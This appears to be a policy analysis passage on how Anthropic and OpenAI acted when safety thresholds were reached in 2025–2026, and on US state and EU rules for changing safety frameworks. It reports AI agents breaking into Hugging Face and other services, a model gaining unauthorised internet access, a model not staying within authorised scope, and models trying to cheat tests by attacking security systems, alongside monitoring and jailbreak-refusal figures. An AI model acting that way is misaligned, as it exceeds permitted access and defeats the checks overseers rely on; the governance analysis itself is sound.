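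Anthropic finished its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, after those discussions had begun. This suggests that the possibility of a rewrite does not stop work that is nearly complete. But Anthropic was able to meet the ASL-3 security standard partly because it had narrowed the standard that month, reducing the set of insiders the safeguards had to stop.

Anthropic has since reported meeting one goal under the new system. In February 2026, it aimed to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and was only moderately confident it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal with an automated system on 6 October, almost three months early. The policy did not threaten a pause if Anthropic failed,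 which fits Karnofsky's view that a realistic public goal can be enough. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and it already had a technical plan when it chose the goal, so it might have built the automated system anyway.

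## What companies did when thresholds were reached

Anthropic finished the safeguards for one of its thresholds on time in May 2025. OpenAI reached a higher threshold in August 2026 before its safeguards were ready, and paused some of its work. By then Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but it also paused some of its training that summer. This makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI paused because of its rule.

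| Date | Rule in force | What prompted action | What the rule required | What the company did | What it rewrote around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | It could not rule out that a model would help people make weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3 filters and security | Released the model with both in place | Narrowed the security standard eight days earlier |
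| August to September 2026 | OpenAI, version 2 | Astra possibly, then officially, Critical in cybersecurity | A halt to development until it had specified Critical safeguards | Paused some training and some work on Astra, then released it with limits | Announced a rewrite of the framework on 18 August |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, version 3 | Its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations | No pause | Paused higher-risk training for several weeks | Had dropped its pause commitment in February |
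| September 2026 | OpenAI, version 2 | A model had gained unauthorised internet access | A review of the safeguards | Paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days | Rewrite under way |
| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI, version 2 | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Adequate safeguards before release | Held the model back | Rewrite under way |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, version 3 | No incident, according to the company | No delay | Moved its next large training run from November to January | As in August |

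### Anthropic's safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which its policy required for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out.

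Anthropic had its safeguards ready, so it had nothing to pause, which is how a conditional commitment is supposed to work. The company had had no public accident like those of 2026 that might explain its effort to prepare them. Both Karnofsky and his critic Habryka think the policy shaped a good deal of the company's work.

However, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet eight days earlier. Under version 2.2 of the policy, dated 14 May, ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process a model's weights. Karnofsky thought protecting against them was unrealistic in the time available, so Anthropic may have been correcting a mistake. Under the old wording, it might have had to delay the release, fall back on interim measures or argue that it complied anyway. Outsiders cannot tell which it would have chosen.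 The filters are therefore better evidence of deterrence than the security measures, because Anthropic did not relax the filter requirement that month.

OpenAI gives a similar account of an early threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company says that in June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, it set out how it was strengthening its safeguards, testing and security. Both companies saw these thresholds coming and mostly knew how to build the safeguards they needed.

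### Astra and the duty to halt

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI says that Astra, a model it was then developing, was not involved. But on the night of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day.

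Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards the model would need. Its response was narrower, pausing only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model worked as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

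A partial pause was arguably enough under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI had so far found only that Astra might be Critical. For a model it expects to reach that level, OpenAI requires additional safeguards during development but does not clearly require a halt. Any required halt is also easy to end, because it lasts only until the company has specified the safeguards. A separate rule covers building them and requires enough protection during development to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. When the Safety Advisory Group recommends further action, it is supposed to choose measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

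Even so, many readers would have expected "halt further development" to mean more. Forlini, for example, writes that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing model development at the Critical level. OpenAI's announcements in August and September give no date on which its new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, so outsiders cannot tell when a duty to halt would have ended.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described larger measures. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

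The threshold may not have caused the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the pause after the Hugging Face incident and says the company used the time to make its training systems more secure. Earlier in the week of the 7 August announcement, an OpenAI employee told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". At least some of the slowdown therefore began before OpenAI publicly said Astra might be Critical.

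OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This may be true, but a company would also rather seem to be following its own plan than reacting to an embarrassing break-in.

The threshold more clearly explains one of the new monitoring rules. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the Hugging Face incident. On 7 August it added a stricter rule for Astra alone, requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. Because Astra had played no part in the incident, its possible Critical rating is the most likely reason for the extra rule. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run a model.

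The monitoring system also includes a small conditional commitment. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing is the default, so nobody has to argue for it. This is similar to the loan terms that automatically raise a borrower's interest rate, except that OpenAI both sets the trigger and runs the monitor.

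### Astra's release

OpenAI had been holding back a large training run for future versions of Astra. It restarted the run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, and in the same post it judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. It began rolling Astra out two days later.

OpenAI had strong evidence for the Critical rating. Astra got a perfect score on a test of whether it could write attacks for known software flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

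OpenAI announced the rating and its approval of the safeguards together, so it never publicly had a model that was officially rated Critical without adequate safeguards. A company could abuse this by delaying the rating until its safeguards were ready, but OpenAI does not seem to have done that. It published its suspicion within a day and held some work back for weeks because of it, when it could have kept quiet until testing was finished.

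The case looks worse for deterrence because OpenAI had published the rule nearly 16 months earlier. It had also promised to start work on safeguards whenever a model appeared likely to cross a threshold, and it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. But in August it was still defining the security requirements for its most advanced research, and it had not updated the framework. Despite the threat of a halt, OpenAI had not fully prepared in time. It may have prepared more than it would have without the rule, but its public statements include no figures that could show this.

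Staffing changes may have made it harder for OpenAI to prepare. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July and described the move as streamlining before a possible stock market listing. If the report is right, this happened weeks before OpenAI first had to act on its promise, though other teams may have taken over the work.

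OpenAI limited what most customers could do with Astra. It planned to offer the model widely but to give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber capabilities, then extend that access to more people doing defensive work. This was consistent with the framework, which lists restricting access to trusted users as one possible safeguard. A lender might attach a similar condition to a waiver.

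OpenAI's tests showed clear improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which still leaves about one attempt in twelve for other safeguards to catch. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI designed and ran these tests and decided what result was good enough.

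OpenAI did not invoke the escape clause covering rivals' releases in any of its announcements about Astra, which suggests that it did not treat competition as a reason to set the rule aside. But a pause of a few weeks is a weak test, because competitive pressure grows the longer a company waits.

By November, a Critical rating seemed less exceptional. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released a second Critical model to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. The model was built specifically to find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI planned to offer it to more approved customers over the following weeks.

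Staff now have reason to expect that a Critical rating will bring a few weeks' delay and a restricted release, not a long halt. This threat is milder but easier to believe, so it could give staff more reason to prepare, as in the earlier worked example, as long as the restrictions last.

### Rewriting the rule during the pause

On 18 August, while its largest training run was still on hold, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May. The company now wanted an approach that went further, and said it intended to involve outside organisations.

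OpenAI had good reasons to revise its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that most of the framework dates from 2023, and that models were now reaching levels that were hypothetical when it was written. OpenAI had also just learned that testing a model could be dangerous long before its release. A better rule might cover more of the training process and require stronger proof that a model behaves as intended.

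But OpenAI also had a much clearer idea of what it would lose by halting. It was revising the rule when, by Kydland and Prescott's argument, it would be most tempted to weaken it. Even if OpenAI makes the framework stricter, uncertainty about the revision may weaken deterrence for a time.

On 18 November, OpenAI described some of its new practices in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company also writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. For most models, these requirements cover more of development than the old rules did. But OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under version 2, that group receives the test results for every covered model. This difference could matter if the new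 framework uses the same wording.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that it was the company's second pause in three months.

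No new threshold explains this pause. If OpenAI finds that its safeguards are not working as expected, version 2 requires it to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but that passage does not mention a pause. OpenAI might have felt bound by the separate requirement to protect Critical models during development, but the timing suggests that it paused because of the incident.

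OpenAI had also withdrawn models for other reasons. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unnamed model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in. Deactivation is harsher than a temporary pause, and it also seems to have been a response to the model's behavior rather than to a capability rating.

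OpenAI decided for itself when the September pause could end. It used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its systems, fixed the ones they found and then restarted training. It announced this three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported vulnerabilities they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

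OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back to meet its safety standards. This fits the framework, which requires adequate safeguards before a High or Critical model is released and treats reliably following instructions as one kind of evidence that safeguards are adequate.

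OpenAI probably lost less by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra than it would have by withholding the original Astra, because its customers could still use the earlier version and some also got GPT-6 Cyber in November. The case still matters because OpenAI gave up a planned release after its own tests, not after a public accident involving that model.

### Anthropic's pauses without a commitment

In June 2026, before that summer's incidents, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyber work. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management, told Axios at the time that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative".

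In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests. On 31 August it reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Version 3.4 of its policy did not require these steps, because the remaining commitment to delay applied only if Anthropic had a clear lead over its rivals.

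*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay of 30 November in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had yet achieved. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay came at an earlier stage of development than the pause in general release that Eadicicco reported on 30 November, and was a larger step.

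In effect, Anthropic made a new conditional commitment not to start training unless its safeguards met the higher standard. But it adopted the standard shortly before applying it, too late to have led anyone to prepare over the summer. The standard could affect later work if staff now expect Anthropic to apply it to subsequent models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

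Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems fair, but only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have begun training. A training run can slip for many reasons, and a company can describe part of an ordinary delay as a safety measure. Outsiders cannot see the original schedule for OpenAI's largest run either.

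The delay does not seem to have alarmed investors. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its share price rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. Other news could have caused the rise, and the essay discussed much more than the delay. If companies find that investors tolerate short pauses, they will have less reason to waive them, but also less reason to prepare, because a pause would do them little harm.

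### Whether OpenAI's rule caused its pause

Both companies would have had strong reasons to slow down even without a rule. Their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and journalists were closely following new disclosures. After the Hugging Face break-in, leading safety experts signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. The Trump administration was also preparing a process for evaluating models before release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra.

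Under this pressure, Anthropic paused without a rule that required it to. OpenAI then paused again in September, when it had reached no new threshold. A company can therefore pause for a few weeks after a public incident whether or not it has promised to. OpenAI might well have paused some training in July and August under any framework or without one.

OpenAI had both an incident and a possible Critical model within a few weeks. The incident and the company's rule could each have been enough to explain its conduct, so the incident does not show that the rule had no effect.

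A pause after an incident is also weak evidence that a rule works, even for someone who starts out undecided. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after a break-in like this a company would pause 95% of the time if its rule works and 80% of the time if its rule has no effect. Someone who began with a 50% belief that the rule works should raise it only to 54% after seeing a pause. If the company had reached the threshold in a quiet period, the two figures might be 60% and 10%, and a pause would raise the belief to 86%.

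Anthropic is also an imperfect comparison, because it had worked under a pause commitment for more than two years before dropping it. In that time it had built security teams, testing methods and habits, so some of its readiness to pause in August may have come from the old rule. The companies could also have influenced each other. Once one had slowed down, the other had less to lose by doing the same and would have looked reckless if it had carried on.

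The rule probably influenced what OpenAI disclosed and which model it restricted more than whether it paused at all. Without a published Critical level, OpenAI would have had little reason to say publicly that it could not rule that level out. It might still have improved security for all its models after the incident, but it would have had less reason to single out Astra for additional monitoring. These effects were modest, but the disclosure warned governments and customers about Astra almost four weeks before its release.

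OpenAI may have found this openness easier because the consequence was mild, as the theory predicts. It could announce its doubts about Astra, continue much of its research and still release the model in early September. If the announcement had meant stopping all development for a year, OpenAI might have been slower to reach the same conclusion.

These pauses were also all short. One of OpenAI's training pauses lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, and Anthropic planned to delay pretraining by at least six weeks. They don't show what either company would do if the missing safeguards took years to build, which Karnofsky feared would happen with ASL-4.

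### What would separate the explanations

OpenAI's internal records could show which event led to each order. If it paused a training run in July, its doubts about Astra in August cannot have been the cause. If managers stopped a run on 7 August that they had approved after the Hugging Face incident, the threshold was probably the cause. The reasons managers gave at the time would also help, although they might have cited the framework to justify a decision they had already made.

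The choice of work to pause could also help show whether OpenAI was responding to the incident or to the threshold. A pause prompted by the incident should cover any capable model that used tools in a poorly protected environment, whereas one prompted by the threshold should focus on Astra and its successors, including work that carried little risk of another break-in. The public accounts describe some of both but do not list the paused projects, so outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

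Evidence about preparation would be even more useful. OpenAI could publish monthly staffing and budget figures for its work on Critical cyber safeguards, starting from April 2025. A steady rise before July 2026 would suggest that the rule had made staff prepare, even if they did not finish. If the figures rose only after the break-in, the break-in would be a better explanation for the increase than the rule.

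OpenAI's threshold for AI that can fully automate AI research is another test case. Version 2 contains the same duty to halt at that level, but no public accident has forced the company to confront it. OpenAI may already have staff working out what safeguards such a model would need. If they began before OpenAI announced the rewrite and slowed down afterward, that would suggest that the rule had worked and that the expected reset had weakened it.

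## Who outside a company can refuse or penalise a change

By late 2026, California, New York and Illinois had each passed a law on large AI developers' safety frameworks, and the European Union had a code of practice backed by its AI Act. Under all three state laws, an attorney general can seek a fine from a company that breaks its own framework. If the company rewrites the framework first, it only has to publish the new version and give a reason. A company that cannot keep a commitment therefore has a new reason to reset it rather than waive it, because a waiver can now lead to a fine.

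### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These developers must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish it and comply with it.

The company still decides what its framework contains. It must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it defines capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies and how it reviews them before a release or extensive internal use. But it does not have to adopt any particular threshold or promise a pause, so it could obey the law with a framework that never requires a delay.

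The law also covers only certain dangers. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Automated AI research is not on the list, although it could lead to one of these outcomes, so it is unclear whether California could enforce Anthropic's remaining commitment to delay, which depends on the company's AI research threshold.

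If a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the statute sets no waiting period. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the statute does not define "material modification". A company could apparently loosen a rule, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later.

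Two other duties make secretly replacing a framework riskier. When a company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the steps it took to follow its framework. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that claimed to follow its published framework after secretly replacing it could therefore be breaking the law.

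Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut this maximum from $10 million while debating the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

Employees may notice a waiver long before the attorney general does. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks when they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. A company breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework, so these staff can report a secret waiver. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Contractors do not get this protection, and other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

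### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the revised text, repeats most of California's duties, including the requirement to justify changes within 30 days. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act gives private citizens no right to sue.

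New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with this office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. Although the company must file first, as with a licence, the Act does not mention any power to reject a statement because the company has weakened its safety framework.

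The office's power to make rules may matter more. The office can consider further reporting and publication requirements, including a requirement that companies send it their frameworks. It might therefore be able to demand a list of every changed commitment without a new law.

New York's legislators originally planned tougher measures. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the fines were once $10 million and $30 million. The original bill also required outside auditors, but lawmakers dropped that requirement before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

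Illinois has since required such audits in SB 315, which became law on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires this (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The fines match New York's, and again only the attorney general can seek them (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

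The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, describes how the audits should work. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, including with its own framework. The report must describe any material deviation and the reason for it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, so a company would find it hard to keep a waiver secret for much longer than a year.

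The auditor cannot block a release, however, and compares the company's conduct only with the framework currently in force. Zhu notes that an auditor who reads only the current text will treat every unnoticed change as the new baseline. If a company drops a promise to pause and publishes its reasons, the auditor should find that it complied. But the audit also covers the duty to publish material changes, so someone outside the company will have to check for unpublished ones.

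### The European Union

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to maintain a safety and security framework and assess it at least once a year. According to Zhu, every update needs a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. The company must also send the update within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The office can quickly compare the two versions, but the company does not need its consent to change the framework.

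Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the AI Act binds them either way. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model, under Article 93. Loosening a framework does not automatically break the Act, so the Commission may not be able to use these powers against a reset. Still, of these regulators, the Commission is the closest to a lender that can refuse a waiver.

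| Instrument | Must the company follow its own framework? | May it rewrite the framework? | Who learns of a change? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes, without approval | The public, within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes | Yes, without approval | The public, within 30 days; the state office could also require a copy | $1 million, then $3 million |
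| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2028) | Yes, with a yearly audit | Yes, without approval | The public, within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | Yes, if it signs the code | Yes, without approval | The AI Office, within five business days | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaking the Act |

### Which document the law reaches

Some companies now keep a separate document for these laws. OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not its better-known Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under SB 53. The same document is also the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU code.

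The choice between the two documents affects the promise OpenAI faced in August 2026, when it suspected Astra had reached the Critical level. Both describe that level of cyber capability in nearly the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards. The compliance document rules out deploying a model that is too risky and permits further development of one whose risk is acceptable. It does not spell out what happens to development when the risk is too high.

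If OpenAI's choice of document determines which one California can enforce, the state can fine it for breaking the milder document but not for ignoring the duty to halt. In that case, OpenAI would also have no legal duty to justify changes to the Preparedness Framework, which it announced in August that it would rewrite.

The attorney general could dispute this. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework also fits that definition. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices. The ban on misleading statements is broader, because it covers anything a developer tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, the company might be liable even if that document were purely voluntary.

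Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary policy. Zhu found that the framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but readers cannot check the changelog against the first three because Anthropic has withdrawn them. In February, Anthropic also moved its security audit commitments from the voluntary policy into the framework, without pointing out the connection. Zhu groups such moves with weakenings, but this one may have made the commitments harder to break if California can enforce the framework and not the voluntary policy.

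These separate documents also make it harder to tell whether SB 53 has made companies more open. Zhu found that companies failed to fully disclose 60% of material changes in revisions before January 2026 and 67% in later ones. The comparison covers only eight revisions, too few to show a trend. The legal duty may not have applied to some of these revisions, if the companies treat a separate document as the official one.

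### What a fine adds to the price of a waiver

In the earlier worked example, where safeguards cost $40 million and a pause $100 million, staff stop preparing once they put the chance of a waiver above 60/(100 − *k*). Here *k* is the cost of a waiver, which is $10 million before any fine. Suppose the attorney general always discovers the waiver and wins the maximum fine:

| Fine | *k*, in millions of dollars | Chance of a waiver above which staff stop preparing |
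|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 66.7% |
| $1 million (California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois) | 11 | 67.4% |
| $3 million (a later violation in New York or Illinois) | 13 | 69.0% |
| $10 million (California's earlier maximum) | 20 | 75.0% |
| $30 million (New York's earlier maximum) | 40 | 100% |

The fines the states adopted hardly affect the decision. New York's original $30 million fine would have given staff a reason to prepare unless they were certain of a waiver. Even a fine that size would matter little to a company that stood to lose billions from a pause.

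A fine based on turnover rises with a company's sales. If this company had $20 billion in worldwide sales, a 3% fine would be $600 million. A 5% chance of that fine would add $30 million to the expected cost of a waiver, the same as a certain fine at New York's original maximum.

A lawsuit could also hurt a company beyond the fine, because it would attract publicity and might expose internal messages about why leaders granted the waiver. If Karnofsky is right that companies work hard to avoid embarrassment, a small fine could have a larger effect than the table suggests.

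But penalties for breaking promises also encourage companies to make vague ones, and larger fines strengthen that incentive. It is much harder to catch a company breaking a promise of "appropriate" safeguards than a promise not to release a model until outside testers have failed to break its filters. OpenAI's compliance document is vague in places. The company "may solicit" outside advice and promises to keep risks within "acceptable levels", though it may have chosen those words for reasons other than avoiding penalties.

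Minimum requirements for a framework's contents would address this better than higher fines. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, with a shared way to measure whether a model has reached them. Companies could set stricter thresholds but not looser ones.

### Claims that do not depend on AI law

The Federal Trade Commission Act bars companies from deceiving their customers, and states have similar laws. The commission could argue that a company had deceived customers who chose its model because of a safety promise it was not keeping. Its case would be strongest if the company had quietly broken the promise while still advertising it, and much weaker if the company had announced the change and had always reserved the right to make it, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. Consumer law therefore also discourages waivers more than resets.

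Securities law prohibits materially misleading statements to investors, which matters more for Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026). Investors generally sue to recover losses, so they have nothing to recover if a waiver gets a model to market sooner and the share price rises. They would mainly have a claim if the company had misled them about its safeguards and the share price fell after an accident, so the threat of a lawsuit deters only leaders who expect something to go wrong.

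The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors, but companies join it voluntarily, so ignoring an auditor breaks no law. A company that falsely claims to follow the accord would probably violate California's ban on misleading statements, because the claim concerns how the company manages catastrophic risk.

### Making changes visible and slow

Zhu argues that a justification is the wrong thing for lawmakers to ask for when a company changes its framework. It explains why the company made the change, but readers also need to know what changed. Zhu would require companies to list each material change and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text.

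A longer explanation is a poor substitute for a list of changes. Microsoft listed six changes in a revision that contained 21 material ones, and on Zhu's strict measure it failed to disclose 86% of them. Across eight revisions, companies that listed more items tended to hide less, with a rank correlation of −0.58, compared with −0.24 for the length of the explanation. Eight revisions are too few to measure either relationship precisely.

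A list of changes would make criticism more likely. If it raised the chance of discovery from one in ten to nine in ten, the expected value of a penalty of 50 would rise from 5 to 45, which is more than the safeguards cost. A company could still bury an important deletion among hundreds of trivial edits. Groups such as the Midas Project, a nonprofit that records unannounced edits to AI companies' policies, could help find it.

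A notice period would give people time to object before a change took effect. Suppose a company loses 10 a month during a ten-month pause, or 100 in total, and has to publish a looser rule four months before using it. If the safeguards are unfinished, the company loses 40 while it waits and another 10 through criticism. Staff are better off spending 40 on safeguards than losing that 50, even if they are certain that the leaders will change the rule. Leaders who count the danger of an unsafe release as a loss of 60 would also rather accept the pause, because the reset would bring the total loss to 110.

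A company could get around this by announcing a looser rule long before needing it, but the public would then learn about the change in time to respond.

Deciding which changes have to wait would be harder. Nobody would want to delay a stricter safeguard, but some revisions, such as Anthropic's in July 2026, are stricter in one respect and looser in another. A notice period would also keep a faulty test in place for months unless somebody could approve a quick correction.

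### Outside approval and embedded evaluators

An independent body could approve such corrections and refuse changes that only suited the company, but none of the four instruments creates one. Such a body would make waivers harder and show staff which ones to worry about.

The body would have to know what the company's tests had found, and a company could avoid its scrutiny by concluding that its model had not reached the threshold. Embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company with access similar to its employees', would make this harder. Anthropic has already committed to admitting them.

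Suppose outsiders raise *h*, the company's loss from choosing a convenient reading of its tests, from 30 to 60, and staff put the chance of a waiver at 41%. An unprepared company would then lose 60 if it chose the convenient reading and about 63 on average if it admitted that the model had reached the threshold. The company would now lose least by spending 40 on safeguards.

Evaluators have this effect only if they can report what they find. If they need the company's permission to publish, or hope that it will hire them again, *h* may barely rise. Illinois's auditors will have a guaranteed public report but only a yearly assignment. Embedded evaluators could be present when the test results arrive and see how many people were working on the safeguards, so they could collect the evidence about preparation that outsiders lack.

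### Limits shared by several developers

Most of these proposals increase what a company loses by avoiding a pause. A shared limit would instead make pausing less damaging to the company. In the earlier example, smaller losses from a pause made leaders more willing to enforce it.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit of this kind in an essay. Exame reports that he wants developers to agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. They would have to agree on how to measure progress and on what a developer must show before going further. For example, a developer might have to build an alternative to current systems that look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's reasoning. The essay did not announce any agreement between companies.

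One of the measures Pachocki suggests is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ* and perplexity = *e*ᴸ

*L* is the cross-entropy loss, and a lower value means better predictions. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, *L* was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If those figures use natural logarithms, perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely tokens to choose from, fell from about 2.7 to 2.5. Pachocki thinks new capabilities could appear when *L* reaches 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he does not know what they would be. He does not propose that range as the limit.

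A numerical limit would leave companies less room for convenient judgements than a phrase such as "substantial uplift". But developers use different data, so their current figures are not comparable. Training after the first stage can also make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured at that stage, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous model. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures and create common standards for testing and transparency.

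Developers could instead base a shared limit on dangerous capabilities. Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a common minimum is feasible there. But neither DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level, and Anthropic dropped cybersecurity as a category in version 3.0 of its policy.

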